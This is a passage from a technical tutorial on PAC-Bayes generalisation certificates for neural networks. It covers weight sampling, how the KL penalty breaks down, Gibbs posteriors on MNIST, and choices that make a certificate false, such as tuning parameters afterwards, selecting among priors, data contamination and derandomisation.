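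Some published certificates use far fewer draws. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025), which certifies networks built by combining several trained ones, estimates the empirical risk from 10 draws. The paper shows that the error varied little across those draws on all five datasets, which is decent evidence that the average is about right but doesn't supply a failure probability to add to δ. For one merging method, the paper also repeats the evaluation with 1,000 draws and a correction from Hoeffding's inequality, and the certificates stay non-vacuous on all five tasks where merging succeeded. This second calculation is more reliable, although Hoeffding's inequality is loose at low error rates. With δ′ = 0.01 and 1,000 draws, it adds 0.048 to the sampled error, while the kl correction in the table adds 0.018.

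Sampling takes more computation for large networks, since each draw needs a new random number for every weight. García-Pérez and colleagues used small networks and 150,000 sampled models, and report that each run took a few minutes on a desktop graphics card.

Sampling is unnecessary when there is a finite list of candidates, such as Li and Long's recipes. One can test each candidate and compute the average under *Q* exactly, so both δ′ and the correction disappear. Lamb and colleagues put all of *Q* on a single judge from a countable set, which has the same effect. Putting all of *Q* on a single setting of the weights does not work with a Gaussian prior, because that setting has zero probability under the prior and the divergence is infinite.

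For neural networks with Gaussian weights, there are also disintegrated bounds, which apply to one network drawn from *Q* instead of to the average over *Q*. The analyst draws that network once, tests it and deploys it. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) compares the two approaches on 400 networks and finds its disintegrated bound tighter than the ordinary randomised one, without the need to sample many networks. The disintegrated bound comes from a different theorem with its own penalty term, so running the six steps above with *m* = 1 does not give the same guarantee.

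### What to report

Readers should be able to recompute a certificate from the published figures, but often they can't. *Self-Certified Deep Metric Learning with N-Tuple Losses* (Meggison, Zhou and Kabán, 2026) describes networks trained to pick out which image in a small group belongs to the same class as a reference image. The paper follows essentially the steps above, with a bound adapted to groups that share images, and reports a certificate of 0.21 at 97.5% confidence for a predictor with 82.8% test accuracy. It does not give the divergence, the number of weight draws or δ′, so although the certificate may well be right, nobody can check it without rerunning the experiment.

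A complete report states the following:

- The size *n* of the certification set, leaving out any examples that trained the prior. The size matters a great deal: Li and Long's certificate for an empirical risk of 0.021 on 96 examples was 0.219.
- δ, δ′ and the number of weight draws, along with the total confidence and the bound used.
- The divergence KL(*Q*‖*P*) as a total in nats. A figure per example is ambiguous when the prior used part of the data, because the reader cannot tell which number of examples it was divided by.
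- The empirical risk on the certification set, and whether it already includes the sampling correction. Dziugaite and Roy's published training errors for randomised networks do include it, so correcting them again would count it twice.
- The prior: its centre, its variance, and exactly which data influenced either.
- The loss. If it is a surrogate, the report should also give its range and a separate certificate for the error rate.
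- The type of predictor. For one MNIST network, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured test errors of 0.092 with fresh weights for each image, 0.056 with the weights at the centre of *Q*, and 0.057 with a majority vote of 100 draws. The certificate of 0.316 covers only the first.
- The number of configurations tried, with those that changed the prior counted separately, since a reader needs that count to work out any missing union-bound charge. Meggison and colleagues, for example, ran more than 400 experiments and highlighted the best.

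## What the reuse of training data costs

A PAC-Bayes certificate is always higher than the training error it starts from, but the gap can be very different from the amount by which the predictor overfitted. The gap is an allowance for optimism that might have occurred. A test set gives a good estimate of the actual optimism, and in the experiments with data-free priors on real labels, the gap is many times larger than that.

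### One MNIST run, term by term

García-Pérez and colleagues report enough figures to break a certificate into its components. One of their MNIST networks, trained by minimising the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin bound with a data-free prior, has a certificate of 0.335 and a test error of 0.163. The empirical risk in the certificate is 0.174. The network's divergence from the prior is 0.065 nats per image, or about 3,900 nats over 60,000 images.

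That last figure needs some care. García-Pérez and colleagues label it a bound on the empirical risk, and they estimate it from 150,000 networks drawn from *Q*. So 0.174 probably includes the correction for sampling error already. With δ′ = 0.01 the correction would be about 0.003, which puts the average training error of the sampled networks near 0.171. The arithmetic fits this reading, because the formula reproduces the published certificate without any further correction:

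$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(0.174,\;\frac{3{,}900+9.9}{60{,}000}\right)=\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(0.174,\;0.0652)=0.335$$

Correcting 0.174 a second time would give 0.339. The table adds the terms one at a time.

| Term added | Running total |
|---|---|
| Average training error of the sampled networks | about 0.171 |
| Correction for sampling | 0.174 |
| Logarithmic term, 9.9 nats | 0.181 |
| Divergence from the prior, 3,900 nats | 0.335 |

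Without the divergence, the certificate would be 0.181, less than two points above the test error. The KL charge adds the other 15 points.

The test error is slightly lower than the training error, so the test set shows no optimism. In all three runs that García-Pérez and colleagues tabulate this way, the test error is about 0.01 below the empirical-risk figure, so the official test images may be a little easier than the training images and could be masking some optimism. Even a full percentage point of masked optimism would be about a fifteenth of what the bound allows for.

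The certificate also falls slowly as the divergence shrinks. In this run, with the same training error, halving the divergence would lower the certificate only from 0.335 to 0.284, and cutting the divergence by 90% would lower it to 0.221.

### A lucky predictor with the same figures

The bound charges so much because a much worse predictor could have produced the same figures. Imagine a prior over predictors that each err on a random 33.5% of all possible images, independently of one another. On any 60,000 training images, a tiny share of these predictors will happen to err on only 17.4%. That share is roughly

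$$e^{-60{,}000\,\times\,\mathrm{kl}(0.174\|0.335)}\approx e^{-3{,}900}$$

Let *Q* be the prior restricted to those lucky predictors. The divergence of *Q* from the prior is the logarithm of one over their share of the prior, so it is also about 3,900 nats. *Q* has an empirical risk of 0.174 and a risk of 0.335, which is exactly the largest risk the certificate allows.

The MNIST network and this lucky predictor have the same training error, divergence and sample size, and the bound uses nothing else about them. Any valid limit computed from those three numbers has to cover the lucky predictor, whose true error is 16 points above its training error. Real networks trained on digits may include nothing like it, but the theorem makes no assumption that would rule it out, so the bound for every network has to allow for it.

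### Information about the sample, and a badly placed prior

One can split the divergence itself into two parts. Write *Q*_S for the posterior that a training method produces from sample *S*, and *Q̄* for the average of these posteriors over all the samples that might have been drawn. Multiply and divide by *Q̄* inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)\big]=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_S}\!\left[\ln\frac{Q_S(w)}{\bar Q(w)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_S}\!\left[\ln\frac{\bar Q(w)}{P(w)}\right]$$

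The last logarithm does not involve the sample, so averaging over samples and then over weights is the same as averaging over *Q̄*. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)\big]=I(w;S)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|P)$$

Here *I*(*w*; *S*) is the mutual information between the weights and the sample. It measures how much the weights reveal, to someone who already knows the data distribution, about which sample trained them. The other part measures how much the prior differs from the average posterior. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) proves this identity for network weights.

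The mismatch disappears if *P* equals *Q̄*, the ideal prior, which can't be computed without knowing the data distribution. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) reports that McAllester called it "Langford's prior". *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* points out that it is a legitimate prior because it depends on the data distribution and not on the sample. But even with this prior, the KL term still equals the mutual information on average over samples.

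For the thousand coin-flip classifiers, the expected KL term consists entirely of mutual information. Each classifier is equally likely to win, so the average posterior equals the uniform prior and the mismatch is zero. The winner's identity carries ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of information about the sample, all of it due to chance.

By contrast, when a model learns something real, most of the divergence can come from the mismatch. Suppose a model's single weight estimates the mean of a quantity with variance 1 from *n* = 60,000 measurements. The true mean is 1, the prior is a standard Gaussian centred on 0, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the sample average with variance 1/*n*. The expected divergence is then ½ ln *n*, or 5.50 nats. The mutual information contributes ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, and the mismatch contributes the other 5.15.

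So 94% of the penalty in this example comes from learning where the mean is, which any other sample would have shown equally well. Learning this does not make the training error optimistic, but a data-free prior cannot avoid the penalty for it. A prior trained on separate data can, which is why learned priors lower certificates so much.

A single run cannot show how the 3,900 nats divide, but the tiny divergences obtained with learned priors suggest that mismatch makes up a large share.

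### How the charge grows with the number of weights

With independent weights, the divergence is at most the number of weights times the largest term in the sum, as *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes. A term is usually about the size of the one in the one-weight example. Determining a weight to a precision of about 1/√*n* adds roughly ½ ln *n* nats, so *d* such weights add roughly (*d*/2) ln *n*.

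At 5.5 nats per weight, the KL divergence for a network with a million weights is 5.5 million nats. With 60,000 training images, that is 92 nats per image, which makes the certificate useless. García-Pérez and colleagues' network also has about a million weights, but its KL divergence is less than 0.005 nats per weight. A non-vacuous certificate at this scale therefore requires a posterior that leaves nearly all the weights almost as random as under the prior. This randomness also increases the test error, from 9.6% for the single network at the centre of *Q* to 16.3% for the randomised predictor.

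Smaller networks can do better for this reason. In *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, Ujváry (2023) trained a Gaussian posterior on MNIST for a network with 118,000 weights and got a divergence of 0.020 nats per image and a certificate of 0.229. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got 0.138 and 0.316 for a network with 1.2 million weights. Ujváry attributes the difference to network size. But the training objectives also differed, and the smaller network fitted the training data less closely, so size probably explains only part of it.

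García-Pérez and colleagues think the main problem with PAC-Bayes bounds is that the KL penalty scales with the number of parameters, while far fewer directions matter to a network's predictions. This is a fair description of independent Gaussian posteriors, but other posteriors can have a much lower KL penalty.

### The best possible posterior

For the lambda form of the bound, one can write down the best posterior exactly. With λ fixed, the bound is

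$$\frac{n\lambda\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}$$

and only the first two terms of the numerator depend on *Q*. Define a new distribution by reweighting the prior:

$$Q_\lambda(h)=\frac{P(h)\,e^{-n\lambda\hat L(h)}}{M_\lambda},\qquad M_\lambda=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{-n\lambda\hat L(h)}\right]$$

This is the Gibbs distribution, or Gibbs posterior. It favours predictors with low empirical risk, and more strongly as *n*λ grows. Now write out the divergence of any *Q* from it:

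$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}+n\lambda\hat L(h)+\ln M_\lambda\right]$$

Rearranging gives

$$n\lambda\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\lambda)-\ln M_\lambda$$

The term −ln *M*_λ does not depend on *Q*, and the divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only at *Q* = *Q*_λ. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the unique minimiser, and the lowest value of the bound is

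$$\frac{-\ln M_\lambda+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}$$

For any other posterior *Q*, including the best Gaussian, the bound exceeds this minimum by KL(*Q*‖*Q*_λ)/(*n*λ(1 − λ/2)). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) derives the same kind of minimiser for another linear bound, using the change-of-measure inequality that is also used in the PAC-Bayes proof.

The minimum depends on how much of the prior fits the data well. If a share *v* of the prior has an empirical risk of at most ε, then −ln *M*_λ is at most *n*λε + ln(1/*v*). The bound is therefore low when good predictors make up a large share of the prior, however many weights they have. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) proves a related result for a single predictor drawn from the Gibbs distribution. The predictor's generalisation error is smaller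 when a larger share of the prior fits the data at least as well as it does.

In a simple hypothetical example, a model multiplies its input by the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, and the prior makes each uniform between −1 and 1. The right product is zero, and with *n* = 60,000 examples a good fit needs |*ab*| below 1/√*n*, or about 0.004. A posterior that keeps both weights within 0.004 of zero has a KL divergence of 11.0 nats from the prior. But the model fits well if either weight is near zero, so the good settings form a cross, which contains 2.7% of the prior's probability. Restricting the prior to this cross gives a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats. A posterior that treats the two weights as independent can cover one bar of the cross, with a KL divergence of about 5.5 nats.

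Neural networks have many such redundancies. Singular learning theory, which studies models where different weights give the same predictions, describes their effect with a coefficient that multiplies ln *n*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that this coefficient is *d*/2 in regular models, where every weight matters separately, and smaller in singular ones. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, extend this analysis to PAC-Bayes bounds for the Gibbs posterior, with applications to matrix completion and neural networks. Their results show that the complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound need not be proportional to the number of weights, but they concern how the bound scales and do not provide certificates for trained networks.

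### Sampling the Gibbs distribution on MNIST

In *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much Gaussian posteriors lose in practice. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from a complicated distribution by simulating a particle moving over a landscape whose low ground corresponds to high probability. It needs only relative probabilities, so it works without knowing *M*_λ. They ran four chains of 5,000 samples each on small networks, with λ = 1 and the bounded cross-entropy as the loss, and compared the results with Gaussians trained on the same bound.

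The divergence was harder to get, because it does require *M*_λ. They used thermodynamic integration, which strengthens the weight on the data gradually from zero:

$$-\ln M_\lambda=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q_{\beta\lambda}}\big[n\lambda\hat L(h)\big]\,d\beta$$

The samples come from the prior at β = 0 and from the Gibbs distribution at β = 1. Sampling at 7 to 13 values of β gives points on the curve, and the area under the curve gives −ln *M*_λ. Subtracting *n*λ times the loss at β = 1 from −ln *M*_λ gives the divergence.

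The table shows their estimates of the error rate with all 60,000 training images, at a nominal confidence of 95%. The binary task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the second task uses images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels.

| Task | Posterior | Training error | Divergence per image, in nats | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Gaussian | 0.096 | 0.011 | 0.164 |
| Binary | Gibbs | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.108 |
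| Reduced images | Gaussian | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.238 |
| Reduced images | Gibbs | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.186 |
| Full MNIST | Gaussian | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.207 |
| Full MNIST | Gibbs | 0.065 | 0.033 | 0.176 |

The Gibbs certificates are 5 to 6 percentage points lower than the Gaussian ones on the first two tasks and 3 points lower on full MNIST. Ujváry's thesis also gives a Gaussian certificate of 0.229 on full MNIST, using as many weight draws as for the Gibbs samples, which widens that gap to 5 points. The Gibbs posterior has the higher divergence in every case, but its better fit more than offsets this.

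With half the data, the gains were smaller, at 2.6 points on the binary task and 0.5 on full MNIST. For the reduced images, the paper gives a Gibbs certificate of 0.189, but the thesis gives 0.238, only 0.7 points below the Gaussian. The thesis must be right, because the training error and divergence in the paper imply a certificate of at least 0.211.

### Why these are estimates and not certificates

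A certificate needs an upper bound on the divergence, with a known probability that the bound fails. For a Gaussian, the divergence can be calculated exactly with a formula. For the Gibbs samples, Ujváry and colleagues had to estimate it, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

Some of them make the certificate too high, which is harmless. The method adds a margin for sampling error at each value of β, and these margins seem to be large. The exact Gibbs distribution minimises the sum of the training loss and the divergence per image, so no Gaussian can have a lower sum. Yet the reported sum is lower for the Gaussian in three of the six comparisons. With half of the reduced images, it is 0.063 for the Gaussian and 0.081 for the Gibbs samples. The true advantage of the Gibbs distribution may therefore be larger than the table suggests.

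Other errors could make the certificate too low. A finite chain samples from a distribution near the Gibbs distribution, and the calculation leaves out the divergence between the two. The samples are also correlated, but the usual correction assumes independent draws. Ujváry and colleagues thinned the chains to reduce the correlation, and their convergence checks looked good, but such checks cannot prove convergence.

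The area calculation also assumes that the curve is convex, so that joining points on it with straight lines overestimates the area. The paper's proof of convexity has a sign error, and the claim is false in general. If 90% of the prior has a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, the curve starts out concave, and straight lines can underestimate the area. Using the curve's height at the left end of each interval for the whole interval would avoid underestimating the area, because the curve never rises.

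Ujváry and colleagues also computed a more cautious version, assuming only that the sampled distribution is not much further from the Gibbs distribution than the Gaussian is. The values for the three tasks are 0.118, 0.192 and 0.188, still below the Gaussian certificates. Using Gaussians therefore quite likely raises the certificate by several percentage points on these tasks, but nobody can verify the assumption, so even these values have no guaranteed confidence level.

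Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, applied the same idea to larger networks. They describe the divergence as the area between the curve of training error, plotted against the weight on the data, and its final level. Real labels are easy to fit, so the error falls while the weight is still small, and the area is small. With random labels the error falls late and the area is large. The divergence of a Gibbs posterior therefore reflects how hard the data were to fit, even if the final training error is near zero in both cases.

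On the ten-class MNIST task, they report a bound of 0.247 for a fully connected network, against 0.316 for the best Gaussian result from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The training error in this run is 0.012 and the test error is 0.034, a gap of about a tenth of the amount the bound adds to the training error.

The 0.247 is not a certificate either. Rigorous limits on the sampling error would have required impossibly small training steps, so Maurer and colleagues calibrated the area instead. In their binary experiments, they trained the same network on random labels, for which the true error rate is one half, and scaled the area so that the bound equalled one half. They then applied the same scaling factor to the real labels. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST, so the calibration reduced the penalty in the bound. The resulting bounds held in all their experiments, but no theorem guarantees that the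 same factor suits both sets of labels.

### Which parts of the charge can be reduced

The sources of slack differ greatly in size and in what it takes to reduce them. The figures below refer to García-Pérez and colleagues' run with the certificate of 0.335.

- **Sampling the weights** adds about 0.003 to the empirical risk. A million draws would cut this to 0.001, at the cost of computing time.
- **The logarithmic term** hardly matters next to a large divergence. Removing all 9.9 nats would lower the certificate by 0.0002.
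- **An imperfect search** is often fixable. Better tuning of the KL weight brought the certificate for the same architecture down to 0.315.
- **The Gaussian shape of the posterior** may cost several points, judging by the small networks. Richer posteriors can recover some of this, but only if one can prove an upper limit on their divergence.
- **A badly placed prior** is probably the most rewarding target, and training the prior on separate data is the usual remedy.
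- **Information about the sample** remains under any prior. Noisier weights or a training method that depends less on individual examples can reduce it, usually in exchange for a higher training error.
- **The form of the bound** leaves some slack even with an ideal prior and posterior, and no amount of training removes it.

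## Choices that make a certificate false

The errors in this section are more serious than looseness, because a loose certificate is still true. They give a number that is too low or attach it to a claim that the theorem does not support, even though the arithmetic often looks fine.

### Tuning a parameter that the theorem fixes

Catoni's bound has a free parameter β, and each positive value gives a different limit:

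$$L(Q)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-e^{-\beta}}\left[1-\exp\!\left(-\beta\hat L(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)\right]$$

For a single β fixed in advance, this bound holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ. It has no ln(2√*n*) term, so with a good β it is lower than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. But each β has its own set of samples on which the bound fails, as each coin-flip classifier does under Hoeffding's inequality, so the lowest bound over many values of β is no longer guaranteed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

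Foong and colleagues call this minimisation "illegal". It gives exactly the kl inverse without the ln(2√*n*) term. Whether the bound holds without that term is an open question, so the stated confidence is unproven but not known to be wrong.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, prove a version that holds for every β simultaneously, so an analyst can use whichever value gives the smallest bound on the data. This adds ln(2 + √(2*n*)) to the numerator. Alternatively, the analyst can fix a short list of values beforehand, which adds the logarithm of the list's length instead. The table compares the options for the five-vote maths predictor, with 659 problems, an observed error rate of 0.039 and a divergence of 1.39 nats.

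| How β was chosen | Charge in nats | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance at 0.5 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Fixed in advance at 0.1 | 0 | 0.110 |
| Best of 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0, listed in advance | 2.3 | 0.073 |
| Best of all values, uniform version | 3.6 | 0.077 |
| Best of all values, no charge | 0 | 0.065 (unproven) |

The list of ten beats the uniform version here only because it happens to include values close to the best one. The uniform version doesn't require choosing good values in advance. Lamb and colleagues note that the uniform version is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound in another form, so its only advantage over Maurer's version is that 2 + √(2*n*) is a little smaller than 2√*n*.

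A reader can spot the error in the formula, where an "optimised" β or λ appears beside ln(1/δ) with no extra term to make the bound hold uniformly over its values. The omission hardly matters with many examples. For 30,000 examples the extra term is 5.5 nats, which adds about 0.0003 to the certificate of 0.049 in the earlier worked example. With 659 problems, leaving it out makes the certificate more than a percentage point too low.

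Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues identify this mistake in two published proofs for losses without a fixed upper limit, one by Guedj and Pujol and one by Hellström and Durisi, who later corrected theirs. To repair such proofs, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues propose rounding the divergence up to a whole number of nats, fixing the best parameter for each of the *n* possible values in advance, and applying a union bound. This adds 1 + ln *n* nats, or 11.3 for 30,000 examples.

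### Keeping the best of several runs

Choosing among runs requires no correction to the bound if they share a prior, but choosing among *K* priors adds ln *K* nats to the complexity term. Different data splits give different priors, and so do different random seeds if the prior is centred on the starting weights.

The table shows the effect for a predictor with an empirical risk of 0.05 and a divergence of 5 nats, at 95% confidence.

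| Priors to choose from | Charge in nats | Certificate, 300 examples | Certificate, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.163 | 0.059 |
| 10 billion | 23.0 | 0.222 | 0.062 |

Only ten settings with ten values each give ten billion possible priors. *K* counts every prior that the search could have chosen, not only those it tried. If a search takes 20 steps, and at each step the last certificate decides which of two priors to try next, it tries about 20 priors but could have ended at any of about a million. ln *K* is therefore about 14 nats, not ln 20 ≈ 3. Settings that vary continuously must be restricted to a grid, like the one for the prior's variance, because otherwise the possible priors can't be counted.

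In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried several splits, giving the prior between 50% and 80% of the data, and kept the split with the best certificate. They do not mention correcting the bound for this choice. If there were four splits, a union bound would add ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, which is negligible for their full datasets. But they also cut the datasets down to study learning from few examples. The smallest version of Spambase has 92 examples, so a 50% split leaves 46 for the certificate. Even with no errors on those 46 and a posterior equal to the prior, the certificate at δ = 0.025 is 0.128, and the correction raises it to 0.154.

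They also took their settings, including the prior's width, from earlier work in which those settings had done well on the same datasets. This is also selection, but it is spread over two papers and is much harder for a reader to notice. The necessary correction to the bound is probably small, but calculating it requires knowing how many settings the earlier work tried.

Choosing the prior with data outside the certification set avoids the correction for selection. For example, the prior can be chosen by its error on part of the data reserved for building it. Averaging the certificates over all the seeds also avoids the correction, because it involves no selection, but the average only summarises several certificates and is not a certificate for any one predictor.

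### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

The theorem also requires δ to be fixed before the sample is drawn. Suppose a company wants to announce an error rate below 10%, and its analyst lowers δ until the certificate rises to just under 10%. If that happens at δ = 0.001, the company will announce the result with 99.9% confidence. If the true error rate is 10.5%, every such announcement is false, and the stated confidence is highest for the most misleading samples.

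The same problem arises in significance testing. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states that the usual guarantee for p-values covers only levels fixed before anyone sees the data. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, warns that choosing the level from the data can raise the true error probability above the stated one.

If the analyst never uses a δ above 0.05, they can claim 95% confidence in the reported limit, but not 99.9%. Lowering δ only raises the limit, so whenever the 95% limit is true, the 99.9% limit is true too, and the procedure fails at most 5% of the time.

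Koning's solution uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. With e-values, the analyst can choose the level δ after seeing the data, and the guarantee holds on average. Suppose a false claim at level δ scores 1/δ and a true claim scores zero, so that a false claim scores 20 at δ = 0.05 and 1,000 at δ = 0.001. The average score over all possible samples is then at most 1.

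The PAC-Bayes-kl bound already has this property. In its proof, *Z*/(2√*n*) has an expected value of at most 1, and it exceeds 1/δ whenever the bound fails at level δ. The average score is therefore at most 1 however the analyst picks δ. This limits only the average over samples, so it doesn't justify 99.9% confidence in one particular announcement.

### Certification examples that the prior has already seen

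Many people now start from a model that someone else pretrained on data they cannot inspect. Lamb and colleagues say that this model may contain a lot of information about the distribution, but must be independent of the certification sample. Their benchmarks are public, and they write that they are "not aware" of them forming part of the models' training data. That is reasonable, since they did not train the models, but their certificates depend on the benchmarks being absent from that data.

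Suppose a pretrained model has a true error rate of 0.20. Its developers fix it as the prior and do no further training, so the divergence is zero. They certify it on 1,344 examples, the size of one of Lamb and colleagues' benchmarks. If the model has memorised the answers to 30% of these examples, its observed error rate will be about 0.14. The 95% certificate is then 0.179, which is false because the true error rate is higher.

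No term in the bound can correct for overlap between the training corpus and the examples used to compute the certificate, because nobody can count the models that a different training corpus would have produced. If the developers can identify the overlapping examples, they can delete them, provided they do so without looking at which ones the model gets right. Here that leaves 941 examples and a valid certificate of about 0.252, less than one percentage point above the 0.244 that 1,344 clean examples would give. If they cannot identify the overlap, they need new examples, preferably written after the model's training ended. A much higher error rate on the new examples than on the old ones is a warning sign of overlap.

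Near-duplicates cause the same problem within a single dataset. A random split can put one photograph of a patient in the prior's share and another in the certification set, so splitting by patient is safer. Preprocessing can also leak information. Rescaling the inputs using averages over the whole dataset makes the prior depend on the certification inputs. The effect is usually tiny, and computing the averages from the prior's share alone removes it with almost no extra work.

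An extreme version of the error treats a trained network as if it had been chosen before the training data were drawn. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, give a formula meant to certify any trained network from its training data. They divide the possible inputs into regions, then use the training loss and the number of training examples in each region. The formula has no term for how much the network learned from those examples.

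A lookup table is a good test of such a formula. Suppose it stores the right answers for 1.2 million training images and gives a wrong answer for every other image. Its training error is zero and its risk is 1. With 200 equally filled regions and 90% confidence, Than and Phan's formula bounds its risk at about 0.24. The theorem allows the model to depend on the training data, so it should cover the lookup table. Because the table's risk exceeds the bound, the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The same test can be applied to any bound that is said to cover a trained model but has no term for how much the model depends on its training data.

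### Certifying one predictor and deploying another

A PAC-Bayes certificate usually covers the randomised predictor, but most people deploy a single network or a majority vote. For a vote weighted by *Q*, there is a simple conversion. If the vote is wrong on some input, at least half of *Q* must be wrong on it, so the randomised predictor errs there with probability at least one half. Averaging over all inputs gives

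$$L(\text{vote})\;\le\;2\,L(Q)$$

The bound for the majority vote is twice the certificate for the randomised predictor, so a certificate of 0.049 becomes 0.098. For the MNIST network with a certificate of 0.316, the vote's bound is 0.632, although the vote's test error was 0.057. Votes usually do better than a single random draw because errors cancel out, but the factor of two is needed for cases where just over half of the voters are wrong together.

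The conversion does not apply to the network at the mean of *Q*. Imagine a model with a single weight that answers correctly unless the weight lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and let *Q* be a standard normal distribution. The randomised predictor errs 8% of the time. The mean weight is zero, so the model at the mean is always wrong. (For a linear two-class classifier with Gaussian weights, the mean and the majority vote give the same answers, so the factor of two does cover the mean.)

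Real networks behave much better than this example. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the mean network and the randomised predictor had similar test errors, and that the mean network did better on MNIST. So a certificate for *Q* probably holds for the mean network too, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality shows that the mean's loss is no higher than the average loss under *Q*, so the certificate carries over unchanged. This covers logistic regression with cross-entropy, for example. It does not cover the error rate, which is not convex, or neural networks in general. For other cases, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work out exactly what the switch to the mean weights *w̄* costs:

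$$\Omega=\big[L(\bar w)-L(Q)\big]-\big[\hat L(\bar w)-\hat L(Q)\big]$$

If the mean beats the randomised predictor by 4 points on the sample but by only 3 points on new data, Ω is 1 point. The bound for the mean is its empirical loss plus Ω plus the usual PAC-Bayes penalty. Nobody can observe Ω, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the smoothness of the loss and of the network to derive an upper bound on it, which shrinks as the sample grows. The error rate is not smooth, so the method certifies a smooth loss instead.

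Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, take another route. For any predictor *h*, let *a* be the randomised predictor's error rate on inputs that *h* gets right, and *b* its error rate on inputs that *h* gets wrong. Then *L*(*Q*) = *b* *L*(*h*) + *a*(1 − *L*(*h*)), and if *b* is greater than *a*,

$$L(h)=\frac{L(Q)-a}{b-a}$$

For a majority vote, *b* is at least 1/2 and *a* is at least 0, which gives the factor of two again. But the voters' weights may guarantee a higher *b*. With three equal voters, a wrong vote means at least two of them are wrong, so *b* is at least 2/3 and the factor drops to 1.5. After training, Leblanc and Germain adjust the weights so that no group of voters has close to half the total weight. The table gives some of their results in percent.

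| Dataset | Factor-two limit | Test error | New limit | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 46.9 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| HABER | 75.2 | 26.5 | 37.8 | 26.5 |
| CODRNA | 40.2 | 12.0 | 24.7 | 23.6 |

The adjustment halves the bound on ADULT without reducing accuracy, but it nearly doubles the test error on CODRNA. It raises the largest weights and lowers the smallest, and if it goes far enough, a single voter decides every prediction. The factor is then 1, but the voters' errors no longer cancel out, which probably explains the CODRNA result. Someone who cares more about errors than guarantees should prefer the original vote.

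Other methods use the voters' tendency to err on the same inputs. The probability that the majority vote is wrong is at most four times the probability that two independent draws from *Q* are both wrong. If 10% of the voters are wrong on every input, this bound is 0.04, while the factor-of-two bound is 0.20. When errors are concentrated on a few hard inputs, the bound based on two draws can be looser than the factor-of-two bound, as it was on all three datasets in the table.

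A reader can detect a mismatch by checking whether the deployed system always gives the same answer to the same input. If it does, and the certificate is for a randomised predictor, a further argument is needed to relate the two predictors' risks. Deploying the randomised predictor instead is the repair that weakens the certificate least, but it may be unacceptable in practice, as in Leblanc and Germain's example of a breast cancer diagnosis that could change from one run to the next.

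### A limit on the wrong loss

Readers can mistake a certificate for the Brier score for a limit on the error rate, as they can with cross-entropy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label, 0 or 1. Lamb and colleagues certify both the Brier score and the error rate of their safety judges. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the Brier certificate on the BeaverTails dataset is 0.138, which a reader could misread as a guarantee of fewer than 14 errors in 100.

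The Brier certificate gives a much weaker guarantee about the error rate than a reader might assume from its value. A wrong answer puts the predicted probability on the wrong side of one half, so its squared error is at least 0.25, and the error rate can be up to four times the Brier score. A Brier certificate of 0.138 therefore limits the error rate only to 0.552. The certificate that Lamb and colleagues compute directly from the judge's errors limits it to 0.169.

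Computing the second certificate needs no new data and no change to the predictor, so there is little reason to omit it. Readers should be suspicious of a certificate reported without its loss, especially if the paper trains on cross-entropy.

Even a certificate for the error rate may not measure what the user cares about. If 4% of responses are unsafe, a judge that calls every response safe has an error rate of 0.04 but misses all the unsafe ones. Certifying the miss rate requires a separate certificate computed from the unsafe examples alone, with *n* equal to the number of those examples.

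### Dependent examples and a changed distribution

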